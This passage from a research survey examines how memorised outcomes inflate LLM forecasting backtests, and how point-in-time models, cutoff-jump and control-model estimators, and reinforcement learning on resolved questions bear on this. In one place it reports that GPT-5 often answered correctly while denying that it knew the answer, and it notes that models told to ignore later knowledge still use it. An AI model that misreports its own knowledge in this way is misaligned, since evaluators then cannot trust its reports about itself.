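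They then used the models to measure lookahead in stock-market forecasts. Each model rated 61,290 headlines from 2014 to 2024 as good (+1), neutral (0) or bad (−1) for a company's share price. Every headline received two ratings. One, written s_free, came from a model whose training text ended before the year of the headline. The other, s_late, came from the 2024 model. The researchers split the later rating into the earlier one and a remainder, and estimated how well each part predicted the next day's return r:

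r = β₁ s_free + β₂ (s_late − s_free) + adjustments for company and date + error

If the earlier model rates a headline neutral and the 2024 model rates it good, the remainder is +1. A positive β₂ means that shares tend to do better when the 2024 model's rating is more favourable than the earlier model's. Yan and colleagues found a highly statistically significant premium of 26.4 basis points (0.264 percentage points) for each standard deviation of the remainder, which they attribute to lookahead.

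That interpretation is probably too strong. Rearranging the formula gives

r = (β₁ − β₂) s_free + β₂ s_late + …

so β₂ is just the weight on the 2024 model's rating when the earlier rating is already in the formula. Two models that know nothing about the future will still make different mistakes about the same headline, and a second opinion will usually improve the prediction. β₂ could therefore be positive without any lookahead. A useful check would be to take the second rating from another model that also predates the headline, and see whether the premium disappears.

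Using each rating alone gives a smaller difference. A one-standard-deviation change in the earlier models' ratings predicted a return of 28.3 basis points, compared with 33.0 for the 2024 model, about 17% more. Yan and colleagues argue that better training data is unlikely to explain the improvement, because every model was trained on a similar amount of text.

Kelly, Schwab and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models*, built a larger series of models, with 4 billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens. They fed the text to the model in date order and saved a copy at the end of every year from 2013 to 2024, instead of starting again for each year. For the later stage of training, they used existing examples, mostly about coding, mathematics and following instructions, after removing those that mentioned events after the cutoff.

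Their 2024 model averaged 58.1% on seven tests of common sense and language, compared with 48.9% for ChronoGPT, an earlier point-in-time model, and 69.2% for Gemma-3-4B, an ordinary model of the same size. Kelly and colleagues describe the loss in performance as "very little", which is fair for some of the tests but not all. On a set of difficult science questions, their model scored 35.1% and Gemma-3-4B scored 54.9%. Kelly and colleagues attribute most of the difference to scale rather than to the date limit.

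### Can a small model stand in for a frontier model?

A model can do this for some narrow tasks. In the headline test, the lookahead-free DatedGPT ratings predicted returns about as well as those of Llama-3.2-3B, an ordinary model more than twice the size (28.3 basis points against 29.5). *NoLBERT Calls It* (2026) forecasts whether company executives will say a particular word on their next earnings call. Its language model learned from text published between 1976 and 1995, then from earnings calls up to 2023. On 70,231 prediction-market contracts for calls in 2025 and 2026, the model did as well as similar models trained on modern text.

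The evidence from other tasks is less encouraging. *The Information Content of News Embeddings* (2026) compares trading strategies by their Sharpe ratio, which is the average return above that of a safe investment, divided by the volatility of that excess return. A strategy based on a version of ChronoGPT with training text up to 1999 had a ratio of 1.38, while one based on Llama-2 had a ratio of 3.62. The gap may exist because Llama-2 interprets news better or because its training text covered what happened next. Comparing it with a small point-in-time model can't show which explanation is right, because the two models differ in both capability and exposure to later events.

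For this reason, *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (2025) presents the accuracy of such models as a conservative lower bound. If a small model without later knowledge can predict something, it was at least that predictable at the time, and a more capable model might have succeeded where the small one failed.

Models often fail when the task needs detailed knowledge. Qian and colleagues tried FinDendro on three families of point-in-time models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters. The models often picked the first option whatever the question. When the researchers instead compared the probabilities the models gave to each answer, accuracy stayed between 25% and 30%, about the level of guessing, even for facts from before the cutoff.

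These models are even further from replacing a forecasting agent. The largest model from Kelly and colleagues can take in 2,048 tokens at a time, perhaps 1,500 words, while the agents in FABench read several web pages for one question. A tester would also learn little about how well GPT-6 Astra forecasts from another model's score. Yan and colleagues say they don't intend DatedGPT to replace frontier models.

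Larger point-in-time models are possible. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) present a 13-billion-parameter model trained only on text from before 1931. They hope to use it to test whether a model can make discoveries that came after its cutoff, and they have already measured its surprise at nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events. Surprise rose after the cutoff, especially for events in the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off. This test covers horizons of decades, which no ordinary backtest can do. But surprise at a description is not a forecast, and it may partly reflect changes in vocabulary.

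Small point-in-time models are more useful as a reference for measuring what larger models remember. Arunkumar and colleagues gave models only a date and asked whether US economic growth in that quarter was above or below 2%. They scored each model by the chance that it would rank a randomly chosen strong quarter above a weak one, so guessing should score 0.5. But a version of ChronoGPT with a 2011 cutoff scored 0.60 on quarters from 2012 to 2024, which it couldn't have known about. It presumably had general expectations about dates and periods that happened to be right.

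A score of 0.60 on such questions therefore does not show that a modern model remembers anything. Arunkumar and colleagues compared seven modern models with ChronoGPT versions whose training always stopped before the year in question. Six of the seven did significantly better than those versions, which is good evidence of memory. Their lead over a small ChronoGPT model trained on text up to 2024 was not significant after adjustment for multiple comparisons, so it is unclear whether the larger models remember more than the small one.

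## How much does prior knowledge of outcomes inflate a score?

A tester who can't erase a model's memory of the outcomes can instead try to estimate how much that memory added to the score and subtract it. Zhang and Stadie attempt this by treating a score on past questions as a mixture of three things. *Skill* is what the tester wants to measure. *Leakage* is knowledge from after the forecast date, above all knowledge of the outcome. *Recency* is legitimate knowledge that depends on how close a question is to the training cutoff. For example, a model with a December 2025 cutoff should forecast the events of January 2026 better than those of October 2026, because by October its knowledge is ten months out of date.

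A model's scores would decline on questions that resolved after its cutoff even if it had never seen any answers, because its knowledge would be getting older. This undermines the most common check for leakage, which compares scores on questions that resolved before and after the cutoff. Testers usually take a decline as a sign that the model had seen the earlier answers.

### Failing the check without seeing the answers

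Zhang and Stadie collected 1,646 resolved yes-or-no questions from ForecastBench, all originally from forecasting sites and prediction markets. They scored each forecast by how much it outperformed the human crowd, so higher scores are better. Paleka and colleagues recommend this measure.

One test of five leading models used only questions that resolved at least 30 days after each model's stated cutoff, and split each model's questions at their median resolution date. GPT-5, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Kimi K2.6 all did significantly better on the earlier half, by 0.044 to 0.061. An auditor using the usual check for leakage would have concluded that all four models had it, even though the outcomes came after their training text was supposed to have ended.

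The fifth model, MiniMax-M3, had a gap of only 0.017, which was not significant. Its cutoff was January 2026, so its questions covered only March to July of that year. When Zhang and Stadie limited all five models to those months, every gap fell to between 0.001 and 0.017. The size of the gap therefore depended mainly on the length of the period the questions covered.

The paper also cites this result as support for the stated cutoffs, but the support is weak. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, so the model could not have learned outcomes from March 2026 whatever its true cutoff was. If its training text ran a few months past the stated date of September 2024, the leak would have affected only the oldest questions and disappeared from the shorter period, as the recency effect did. Starting each model's questions at its release date would be a better test.

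### Why more questions don't help

Zhang and Stadie also prove that scores alone can never separate leakage from the other two parts. Let g be the time from the cutoff to a question's resolution date, which is negative if the question resolved before the cutoff. Let x be the question's difficulty, judged for example by the crowd's forecast at the time. The model's average Brier score for such questions is

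m(x, g) = m₀(x, g) − L(x, g)

Here m₀ is the honest score, meaning the one the model would get from legitimate information alone, and L is the improvement from leakage. L is zero after the cutoff and zero or more before it. The *inflation*, B, is the average of L over the questions that resolved before the cutoff:

B = E[m₀ − m | g < 0]

A backtest reveals m but not m₀. The theorem says that B can then be anything in the range

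0 ≤ B ≤ E[1 − m | g < 0]

and that every value in the range fits the data equally well. To see why, choose any number t between 0 and 1 and suppose that the honest score before the cutoff was m + t(1 − m). Leakage must then have been t(1 − m), and subtracting it gives back the observed score, m. Asking more questions measures m more precisely but doesn't narrow the range.

Suppose a model's Brier score is 0.15 on questions from before the cutoff and 0.20 on questions from after it. The inflation depends on what the model would have scored on the earlier questions without knowing their outcomes. If recency explains the whole difference, that score would also have been 0.15, and there was no inflation. If recency had no effect, it would have been 0.20, and the inflation was 0.05. It could even have been 0.25, perhaps because the training text covered the earlier period thinly, and then the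 inflation was 0.10. Equal scores before and after the cutoff therefore don't show that a backtest is free of leakage, because leakage may have offset weaker forecasting on the earlier questions.

The top of the range in this example, 0.85, is unrealistic because the model's forecasts without knowledge of the outcomes would have to be certain and wrong every time. A tester could lower the limit to 0.10 by assuming that, without this knowledge, the model would do no worse than someone who always answers 50%. However, that assumption comes from outside the data, and overconfident models sometimes do worse than that.

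*Look-Ahead-Bench* makes this kind of before-and-after comparison. Its language models traded five large technology stocks from April to September 2021, within their training periods, and again from July to December 2024. DeepSeek 3.2 beat a buy-and-hold strategy by 20.7 percentage points in 2021 and trailed it by 1.0 in 2024, and the paper presents this as evidence of lookahead bias. But relative to buy-and-hold, a simple rule that buys recent losers also did 10.8 points worse in 2024 than in 2021, and a rule based on moving averages did 9.9 points better. Neither rule has prior knowledge of outcomes, so market conditions alone can cause changes of about ten points. The results of three commercial point-in-time models are more informative, because these models traded in the same two periods and their results changed by at most 1.3 points.

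### Half a leak gives three quarters of the gain

Leakage can inflate a score considerably even if the model has only a partial memory of the outcome. Let p be the honest forecast and y the outcome (1 or 0). Zhang and Stadie assume that leaked information pulls the forecast some fraction w of the way towards the outcome:

f = (1 − w)p + wy

Subtracting y from both sides gives f − y = (1 − w)(p − y). If b₀ = (p − y)² is the honest Brier score, the actual Brier score is (1 − w)²b₀, and the inflation is

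b₀ − (1 − w)²b₀ = b₀w(2 − w)

Suppose the honest forecast is 0.3, the event happens, and w, the weight on the recalled outcome, is 0.5. The forecast rises to 0.65 and the Brier score falls from 0.49 to 0.1225. This improvement of 0.3675 is 75% of the gain from perfect recall, because the Brier score squares the error and halving the error therefore removes three quarters of the penalty. Even with w at 0.3, the model would get 51% of the full gain.

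The gain also depends on how wrong the honest forecast would have been. If that forecast had been 0.9 instead of 0.3, the same leak would have improved the score by only 0.0075. The share of leaked questions is therefore a poor guide to inflation. In a set of 100 questions, leaks of this strength would improve the average score by 0.003 if they affected 40 questions with honest forecasts of 0.9, but by 0.018 if they affected just five questions with honest forecasts of 0.3.

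The leakage percentage in *All Leaks Count, Some Count More*, also by Zhang and Stadie, measures how much leaked claims influence a forecast, not how much they improve its score.

The formula assumes that leaked information always moves the forecast towards the truth, but some information from after the forecast date may be wrong. The formula also applies only to squared errors. If the score is the chance of solving a programming problem, and that chance is p₀ without a leak, a leak of strength w raises it by w(1 − p₀), so half a leak gives only half the gain of a full one.

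### A jump at the cutoff

Measuring inflation requires outside evidence of how well the model would have done without knowing the outcomes. One option is to use a known training cutoff. The model's forecasting skill should change gradually with the date of the question, but its knowledge of outcomes should stop at the cutoff. The tester estimates the average Brier score (lower is better) just before and just after the cutoff and attributes any sudden increase to leakage. Economists call this method *regression discontinuity*. If the score rises from 0.16 to 0.20 at the cutoff, the estimated inflation there is 0.04.

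The key assumption is that nothing else, such as the mix of questions, changes suddenly at that date. The cutoff also has to be accurate and fairly sharp. FinCutBench allows for knowledge that declines over several months, and a gradual decline would be easy to mistake for an effect of recency.

Other problems make the jump too small. Text about an event keeps accumulating for months, so the model is least likely to have memorized outcomes from just before its cutoff. Some questions that resolve just after the cutoff are effectively settled before it, as when polls leave little doubt about an election. Even a perfect estimate of the inflation near the cutoff wouldn't show how much leakage inflated scores on questions from several years earlier.

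### A comparison with a clean model

Another option, called *difference-in-differences*, is to compare the target model with a clean model, whose training text ends before any of the questions resolved. Suppose the target model's Brier score worsens from 0.15 on questions resolved before its cutoff to 0.20 on those resolved after it, while the clean model's worsens from 0.19 to 0.22 on the same questions. Leakage can't explain the clean model's increase of 0.03, so the tester treats it as the normal effect of ageing knowledge and changing questions. The target model's score increased by 0.05, so the estimated inflation is the remaining 0.02.

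Adding the inflation to the earlier score gives a *leakage-adjusted score*:

adjusted Brier score = measured Brier score + B = 0.15 + 0.02 = 0.17

The clean model used as a control doesn't have to forecast as well as the target, but without leakage, both models' performance must change by the same amount over time. A weak control may make so little use of recent knowledge that its performance hardly declines as that knowledge ages, and the tester will then mistake the target's normal decline for leakage. When Zhang and Stadie replaced a well-matched control, GPT-5, with GPT-3.5 Turbo, their leakage estimate for Qwen3.5 rose from 0.020 to 0.055, although neither figure was statistically significant. A control that declines faster than the target would without leakage can hide real leakage.

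A good control model is hard to find because its cutoff must come before all the questions, and older models are less likely to resemble the target. *AI and Exchange Rate Predictability* (2026) compares GPT-4o with GPT-3.5 to see whether their results diverge after GPT-3.5's earlier cutoff. They might diverge because GPT-4o has memorized exchange rates from those months, or because it is a better model with more recent information about the economy.

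The ideal control would be the same model trained without the later text. Yan and colleagues come close in their main test, which uses small models. They tested DatedGPT and a series of models with 4 billion parameters each. The 2024 version in that series predicted returns 10% better than the versions without later knowledge. Outside researchers can't make such a control for a frontier model.

Zhang and Stadie also tried rewording each question several times and checking whether the outcomes tended to be further from 50% than the model's average forecast. This pattern can reveal partial memory but doesn't measure how much that memory inflates a score, and the method misses perfect memory. On real models, the result depended on how they corrected for overconfidence, so they don't rely on it.

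### Planting the answers

To test the two estimators, Zhang and Stadie created leakage of a known size. They continued training one base model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, in two separate runs on the same 95 million tokens of ordinary text, mixed with invented news reports about 988 questions that had resolved before a pretend cutoff in April 2026. The reports were identical in both runs, except that one run's reports left out the outcomes. The researchers randomly assigned each question 0, 1, 4, 16 or 64 copies of its report.

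The first twin's advantage grew with the number of copies it was trained on. With no copies, its Brier score was about the same as the clean twin's. One copy improved the score by about 0.01, 16 copies by about 0.04, and 64 copies by 0.063. A study of models trained from scratch found a similar pattern with ordinary test questions. One copy of a question and its answer raised accuracy by about one percentage point, 16 copies raised it by 21 points, and 256 copies raised it by 40.

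The gain was also larger on questions that the clean twin got badly wrong. With 64 copies, the gain was 0.010 on the 20% of questions where the twin's errors were smallest and 0.128 on the 20% where they were largest. The formula b₀w(2 − w) predicted most of these gains fairly well but overestimated the gain on the hardest questions, where the model used less of what it had read.

Leakage helps most where the honest forecast turns out to be wrong, and nobody can identify those questions without the outcomes. It didn't help more on questions that looked difficult beforehand. When Zhang and Stadie instead sorted the questions by how uncertain the crowd had been, the gains with 64 copies were 0.068 in the most certain third, 0.068 in the middle third and 0.053 in the least certain third.

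At the pretend cutoff, the contaminated twin had a jump of 0.052, compared with 0.012 for the clean twin. The jump correctly located the leak but overstated its size, since the true average inflation was 0.024. One reason is that 83% of the planted outcomes were "no", so the contaminated twin learned to give lower probabilities to everything. That made little difference before the cutoff, when few questions resolved yes, but it worsened the twin's scores on later questions, 36% of which did. The jump therefore combined better scores before the cutoff with worse scores after it.

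The experiment was also an easy test in one respect. The clean twin's average score differed by only 0.001 before and after the cutoff, so even the usual check would have distinguished the twins. The experiment therefore doesn't show how well the estimators work when recency has a strong effect, which is the situation they are meant for.

### What null results certify

Zhang and Stadie then applied both methods to models from 2025 and 2026, which answered without searching the web. They looked for a jump at the stated cutoffs of four models, using MiniMax-M3 and Claude Opus 4.7 as controls. They also compared five models with GPT-5 on questions that resolved before and after July 2025. None of the nine estimates showed significant inflation.

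The detection limit in the table is the smallest true effect that a test would detect four times out of five.

| Model | Test | Estimated inflation | Detection limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Jump at cutoff | −0.009 | 0.077 |
| Kimi K2.6 | Jump at cutoff | 0.022 | 0.111 |
| GPT-5.4 | Jump at cutoff | −0.051 | 0.098 |
| GPT-5.5 | Jump at cutoff | 0.034 | 0.053 |
| Qwen3.5 | Compared with GPT-5 | 0.020 | 0.098 |
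| Kimi K2.6 | Compared with GPT-5 | −0.016 | 0.047 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Compared with GPT-5 | −0.034 | 0.062 |
| GLM-4.7 | Compared with GPT-5 | −0.031 | 0.052 |
| MiniMax-M3 | Compared with GPT-5 | 0.000 | 0.046 |

These limits are large compared with the differences forecasting researchers care about. For example, every test in the table could miss leakage as large as the market's lead over the best agent in ForecastGym. The twin that had read 16 reports stating each answer gained only about 0.04.

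If the control is sound, a null result is evidence against a large effect at the date tested. The data rule out effects above the upper end of the confidence interval, which is 0.055 for DeepSeek-V3.1. The result doesn't show that the model has no memory of outcomes, or that its scores on much older questions are free of inflation.

The comparisons with GPT-5 are also limited because July 2025 is not the cutoff of any of the five models. Qwen3.5's developer gives its cutoff only as 2026, so the model may have memorized outcomes from both sides of the dividing date, and equally strong leakage on both sides would cancel out. DeepSeek-V3.2's cutoff is probably around the end of 2024, before any of the questions resolved. If so, it could not have memorized any outcomes, and a null result was to be expected. The estimates for DeepSeek-V3.2 and GLM-4.7 are also significantly below zero, which suggests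 GPT-5 is not a perfect match for them.

### The jump for GPT-5.5

A more sensitive test did find a jump for GPT-5.5. ForecastBench archives the forecasts that models submitted while its questions were still open, and these can't reflect leaked outcomes. Zhang and Stadie compared GPT-5.5's forecasts on past questions with the archived forecasts of two earlier OpenAI models, GPT-5 Mini and GPT-5.1. GPT-5.5's advantage over them fell by 0.078 at its cutoff of 1 December 2025 (95% confidence interval 0.057 to 0.124).

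The estimate of 0.034 in the table comes from the same model and date. It may be lower because its two controls have January 2026 cutoffs and could have been trained on many of the same outcomes, which would offset some of GPT-5.5's leakage in the comparison.

This result calls for caution because only 60 of the questions resolved before the cutoff. The same method also produced jumps of up to 0.048 at dates when no model had a cutoff, including a significant one of 0.030 for GPT-5.5 on 1 April 2026. The jump at the real cutoff is larger than any of these, and it remains at 0.061 when the researchers widen the period from 90 to 120 days on each side. This is good evidence that GPT-5.5 has memorized some outcomes from before December 2025, but the size of the effect is uncertain. The effect shouldn't change GPT-5.5's first place in FutureSim, because the questions there resolved from 24 December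 onwards.

### A check on programming problems

Because their method had mostly found no leakage, Zhang and Stadie checked whether it could detect leakage where they expected it. They used LiveCodeBench, a collection of 1,055 dated problems from programming contests, whose solutions often appear online. Relative to newer models, GPT-4o's success rate fell by 9.0 percentage points at its October 2023 cutoff, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's fell by 9.5 points at its April 2024 cutoff. Neither model had a significant drop at any of the other dates tested. When the researchers compared problems of similar difficulty, GPT-4o's drop persisted, but Claude's became marginal.

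Results for newer models were less clear. GPT-5 Mini and Kimi K2 showed no jump. GPT-5 had a significant jump of 11.9 points, but in the opposite direction from what leakage would cause, so GPT-5 and its controls must have changed differently over time for some other reason. The same kind of mismatch could produce a false positive when this comparison is used to detect leakage.

Zhang and Stadie tried to estimate how GPT-4o would have performed on older programming problems without leakage by extending the trend from after its cutoff. Depending on the curve and period they chose, the correction for one version of the model ranged from −10.5 to +17.2 percentage points. They don't give a leakage-adjusted score for the programming problems. A jump in scores at the cutoff can show that leakage exists even when it can't be used to correct the score for the whole backtest.

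### Asking the model what it remembers

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2025), in *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts*, developed a test that needs neither a clean model nor questions from after the cutoff. They ask a model whether a company's share price rose or fell on a certain day, without giving it any news, and let it answer "unknown". *Lookahead propensity* is the total probability that the model gives to the other two answers:

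LAP = P(up) + P(down)

For example, Llama-3.3-70B gave "up" a probability of about 99.99% for Kodak's shares on 29 July 2020, the day after the company announced a $765 million government loan. The shares rose by as much as 318% that day.

The researchers then had the model rate 91,357 headlines from 2012 to 2023 as good (+1), neutral (0) or bad (−1), and used the ratings to predict the next day's return r:

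r = φ × rating + η × LAP + δ × (rating × LAP) + adjustments for company and date + error

A positive δ means that the ratings predict returns better on days the model seems to have memorized. Each step up in the rating predicted a return 0.141 percentage points higher when LAP was 0, and 0.303 points higher when LAP was 1. The difference was highly significant. Gao and colleagues found a weaker effect of the same kind when the model used earnings calls to predict company investment. They present the result as a sign of leakage, not as an estimate of its size.

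The model has clearly memorized some price movements. On days with above-median LAP, the direction it gave without a headline predicted the actual return, while on other days it had no predictive value. It is less certain whether this memorization also influenced the headline ratings. LAP was highest in 2020, when prices were volatile and the press covered companies heavily. A good headline may move a share price more on such days, and a three-point rating can't express how much. Ratings from a model with no memory of the outcomes might therefore also predict returns better on high-LAP days. The proof behind the test rules this out by assuming that LAP is unrelated to the size of unexpected price movements. Repeating the regression with a point-in-time model's ratings would show whether this matters.

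Gao and colleagues' own check is inconclusive. LAP no longer had a significant effect in 2024, after the model's cutoff, but it was below 0.0001 on every day that year, leaving almost no variation from which to estimate an effect.

Their data also show that a simple before-and-after comparison can be misleading. Each step in the rating predicted a difference of 0.209 percentage points in returns before the cutoff and 0.436 after it. Someone using the usual check would have looked for a decline after the cutoff and, finding none, seen no sign of leakage.

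LAP can also miss memories that a model doesn't report. In the FinDendro test, GPT-5 often chose the right answer while denying that it knew the answer. A model like this could have a low LAP and still use what it remembers.

### Does the evidence against instructions survive?

Some of the evidence that models can't ignore later knowledge when told to comes from a before-and-after comparison, so the theorem applies to it too. When Li and colleagues told models to ignore what they knew from after 2022, 52% of the gap between older and newer questions remained. The remaining gap could come from leakage, recency or both.

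The newer questions were only slightly harder for people. Metaculus forecasters, judged by their predictions in the first two weeks of each question, scored 0.232 on the older questions and 0.243 on the newer ones. The models' average scores were 0.11 and 0.24, so difficulty for people explains little of their gap. Recency could still explain some of it, because the human forecasters had up-to-date news for both groups, while the models' knowledge was more out of date for the newer questions.

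The changes at each model's own cutoff are stronger evidence. GPT-5.1's Brier score worsened by about 0.13 after September 2024, and DeepSeek-V3.2's by about 0.17 after the end of that year. Zhang and Stadie attribute gaps of at most 0.061 to recency, even over much longer periods. Gradually outdated knowledge is therefore unlikely to explain changes this large from one quarter to the next, although quarterly averages are too coarse to show a jump on a particular date.

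Comparing DeepSeek-V3.2 with GPT-5.1 on the same questions also gives a simple difference-in-differences. Relative to GPT-5.1, DeepSeek did worse by roughly 0.09 on questions from after 2024 than on questions from the last quarter of 2024. This gap isn't a clean measure of inflation, because DeepSeek's training data may have included more of that autumn's news as well as the outcomes. The instruction prohibited using either, so the conclusion that instructions fail holds up, but the 52% figure doesn't measure how much of the models' performance came from memorized answers.

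## How are models trained on past outcomes, and what do they learn?

Developers can also use scores on resolved cases to improve a model. The usual method is *reinforcement learning*, in which a model makes several attempts at a task and an algorithm makes the higher-scoring attempts more likely. In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) applied this method to Qwen3-32B, a freely downloadable model. They took news articles published up to a past date and generated yes-or-no questions about what would happen next. A second language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, then determined the answers from later articles. This produced 5,120 training questions with forecast dates from July 2024 to January 2025.

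### One training step

Qwen3-32B receives a question with the dated articles and answers it four times, each time writing out its reasoning and ending with a probability. The answers differ because the model chooses its words partly at random. A program then looks up the outcome and gives each answer a logarithmic score as its reward, ln p if the event happened and ln(1 − p) if it didn't, so closer to zero is better. The program then compares each reward with the average of the four:

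advantage = reward − average reward

The algorithm makes every word of an answer more likely if the answer's advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. A larger advantage in either direction causes a larger change. This is a version of Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which developers also use to train models on mathematics and programming.

Suppose the four forecasts are 30%, 50%, 60% and 80%.

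| Forecast | Reward if the event happens | Advantage | Reward if it doesn't | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | −1.20 | −0.55 | −0.36 | +0.54 |
| 50% | −0.69 | −0.04 | −0.69 | +0.20 |
| 60% | −0.51 | +0.15 | −0.92 | −0.02 |
| 80% | −0.22 | +0.43 | −1.61 | −0.72 |

If the event happens, the algorithm reinforces the reasoning that led to 80% most strongly and discourages the reasoning that led to 30%. Nobody checks the reasoning itself, so a bad argument gets the same credit as a good one that reaches the same probability. Each update combines 32 questions, so one pass through the 5,120 questions takes 160 updates.

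### Why one outcome teaches so little

Suppose the evidence in this example supports a probability of 60%. The 60% forecast is then the best of the four, but it never gets the largest advantage on a single question, because the 80% forecast does better if the event happens and the 30% forecast does better if it doesn't. Its average advantage over many such questions is expected to be the largest, at +0.08, compared with +0.06 for 50%, −0.03 for 80% and −0.11 for 30%.

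That average shows up only over many questions. On events with a true probability of 60%, a forecast of 60% beats a forecast of 50% by an average of 0.02 in log score, but the difference on a single question has a standard deviation of 0.20. The average difference reaches twice its standard error only after about 390 independent questions. Generating more answers to the same question doesn't reduce that number, because they all share one outcome.

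A model can combine lessons from different questions only if the questions have something in common. Lee, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models*, give the example of US presidential elections, which happen only once every four years. Related questions also provide less information than the same number of unrelated ones. If 200 training questions depend on who won one election, the model largely sees the same outcome 200 times.

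Levy (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, tested how much random outcomes interfere with training. He trained three versions of a small model on school mathematics problems with answers between 25 and 75. The first was rewarded for giving the correct answer. For the second, he randomly replaced each correct answer with 0 or 100, using the answer as the percentage chance of 100, so an answer of 70 had a 70% chance of becoming 100. The third was rewarded only for answering in the right format. With one set of random draws, the second version did almost as well as the first. With another, it did little better than the third. The same method can therefore succeed or fail depending on how the events in the training set happened to turn out.

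Levy's solution is to train on market prices instead of outcomes. If the market puts a question at 60%, the model is rewarded for answering close to 60%. After training on 512 busy Polymarket questions, a model with only 1.5 billion parameters matched market prices better than Claude 3.5 Sonnet did. Closer agreement with the market doesn't necessarily mean better predictions of events, though, and a model trained only to copy prices isn't rewarded for improving on them.

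Lee and colleagues suggest that the choice between market prices and outcomes should depend on how many similar cases there are. Prices are useful when there are few cases because they are less noisy than yes-or-no outcomes. With many cases, the noise in the outcomes averages out, while any bias in the prices remains. The two can also be combined. Lee and colleagues report that Halawi's team accepted forecasts up to 15 percentage points from the market price in the direction of the outcome. If the price was 60% and the event happened, a forecast of 70% was accepted but one of 95% was not.

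Another option is to ask questions that are harder to get right by luck. Chandak and colleagues point out that a model with bad reasoning still has an even chance of answering a yes-or-no question correctly. It is much less likely to guess the name of Ukraine's next prime minister. This is why OpenForesight uses short-answer questions.

### How much does training help?

Turtel and colleagues tested their trained model on 293 Metaculus questions with forecast dates from February 2025 onwards. Training improved its Brier score from 0.247 to 0.179 (lower is better). Qwen3-235B, a model about seven times the size without this training, scored 0.211. Taking the median of seven forecasts from the untrained Qwen3-32B lowered the score only to 0.239. On another 500 questions, generated in the same way as the training set, training improved the model's score from 0.243 to 0.198.

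These gains are large, but the starting score of 0.247 is almost the same as a model would get by answering 50% to every question. Some of the improvement could also come from learning that most questions of this kind resolve no, which improves the score without any knowledge of the individual events.

An earlier experiment by some of the same researchers used more data. Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, trained a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 on 10,000 Polymarket questions and about 90,000 generated ones (100,000 in their description of the method). They tested it on 1,265 later Polymarket questions, with news headlines from before each forecast date. The model scored 0.215 before this training and 0.190 after it, when they combined seven of its forecasts (lower is better). OpenAI's o1 scored 0.202, and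 the market did much better than either model, at 0.151.

The lead over o1 was barely statistically significant, and combining seven forecasts may account for some of it. A second model, trained on the same questions with a different algorithm, scored 0.192, and its lead over o1 was not significant.

The researchers also simulated buying one share on every question, choosing whichever side was underpriced according to the model's forecast. The seven-forecast version made $52 on bets costing $433, compared with $39 for o1. Nearly all the profit came from questions where the market's probability was between 40% and 60%. Forecasts that are worse than the market's overall can still be useful where the market's probability is close to even. But the simulation assumed that each share could be bought for one cent more than the last quoted price, which may be out of date in a quiet market. Even the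 untrained model made a profit, which suggests that stale prices or leaked headlines may have made the bets look easier than they were.

Chandak and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on the 52,183 questions in OpenForesight and about 2,000 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus. They tested the resulting model, OpenForecaster-8B, on 302 questions about events from May to August 2025, taken from different news outlets. It got a better Brier score than GPT-OSS-120B, a model 15 times its size, although several larger models named the right answer more often. On 449 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, GPT-OSS-120B was clearly better.

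Part of what the model learned was specific to the type of question. In a smaller experiment, training on 20,000 short-answer questions raised accuracy on new ones from 19.3% to 22.4%, but didn't improve forecasts on Metaculus. Training on 20,000 yes-or-no questions improved the Metaculus forecasts but gave almost no improvement on short-answer questions. Training on a mixture of the two gave the best balance.

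### Training the search

In all of these experiments, the models received articles chosen for them, so they learned to forecast from evidence but not to find it. *Do Your Own Research* (Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues, 2026) included the search in the training. Its agent, based on Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, could make up to three web searches per question, read pages and look up financial data, all filtered by date. It made eight attempts at each of 2,113 resolved Polymarket questions. A good final forecast reinforced the whole attempt, including the choice of search terms.

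On 265 later questions, the trained agent scored 0.254 and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.256, where lower is better. Both scores are slightly worse than the 0.25 a model would get by always answering 50%. The test also counted a missing forecast as 0.25, so a model that never answered would have ranked first. Afifi and colleagues describe the agent's result as beating the frontier, but a difference of 0.002 on 265 questions doesn't show which model is better. Even if the difference between their scores had a standard deviation of only 0.1 across questions, the standard error of the average difference would be 0.006.

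The questions were harder than usual because the researchers excluded any that the market gave a probability below 10% or above 90%. They also hid the market price from the agents. When the agents could see it instead, they all scored between 0.186 and 0.215, close to the market's 0.189. Seeing the price improved scores several times as much as any effect of training the researchers measured.

The training did change how the agent behaved. It submitted a forecast on almost every question, up from 79%, and its average calibration error fell from 0.185 to 0.128. It also attempted fewer searches, down from 3.8 per question to 2.25. Afifi and colleagues see this as greater discipline, because the agent stopped repeating searches that had returned nothing. It may also have learned that searching under a strict filter rarely helped.

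Training on Forecast-Dojo instead made a model search more. Ye and colleagues had a large Qwen3 model research 1,028 past events on several dates each, then trained a smaller one to imitate its searches and reasoning. This is *supervised fine-tuning*, in which the model copies examples instead of earning rewards. The small model's tool use rose from 1.4 to 3.7 calls per forecast. On 230 later events, its Brier score improved from 0.924 to 0.749 on the 0-to-2 scale. The improvement is clear, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.139 to 0.214. But assigning equal probabilities to all outcomes would score 0.771, so the model went from worse than that baseline to only slightly better.

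*AlphaBet* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) then used reinforcement learning to train a stronger model, GLM-4.5-Air, on the same 1,028 events. The model's score improved from 0.731 to 0.626 on the same 230 test events and from 0.612 to 0.528 on 343 questions from FutureX. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.624 on the Forecast-Dojo events, but each score has a margin of error of about 0.05, so the difference is too small to show which model is better. The market's score of 0.498 is still much better than either model's.

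GLM-4.5-Air was also trained with the OpenForecaster method, which supplies the articles in advance. When the trained model had to do its own research, it made 8.3 tool calls per forecast, down from 12.4 before training, and scored 0.765, slightly worse than before training. Learning to interpret supplied articles may therefore not help an agent that has to find its own.

### When one training question answers another

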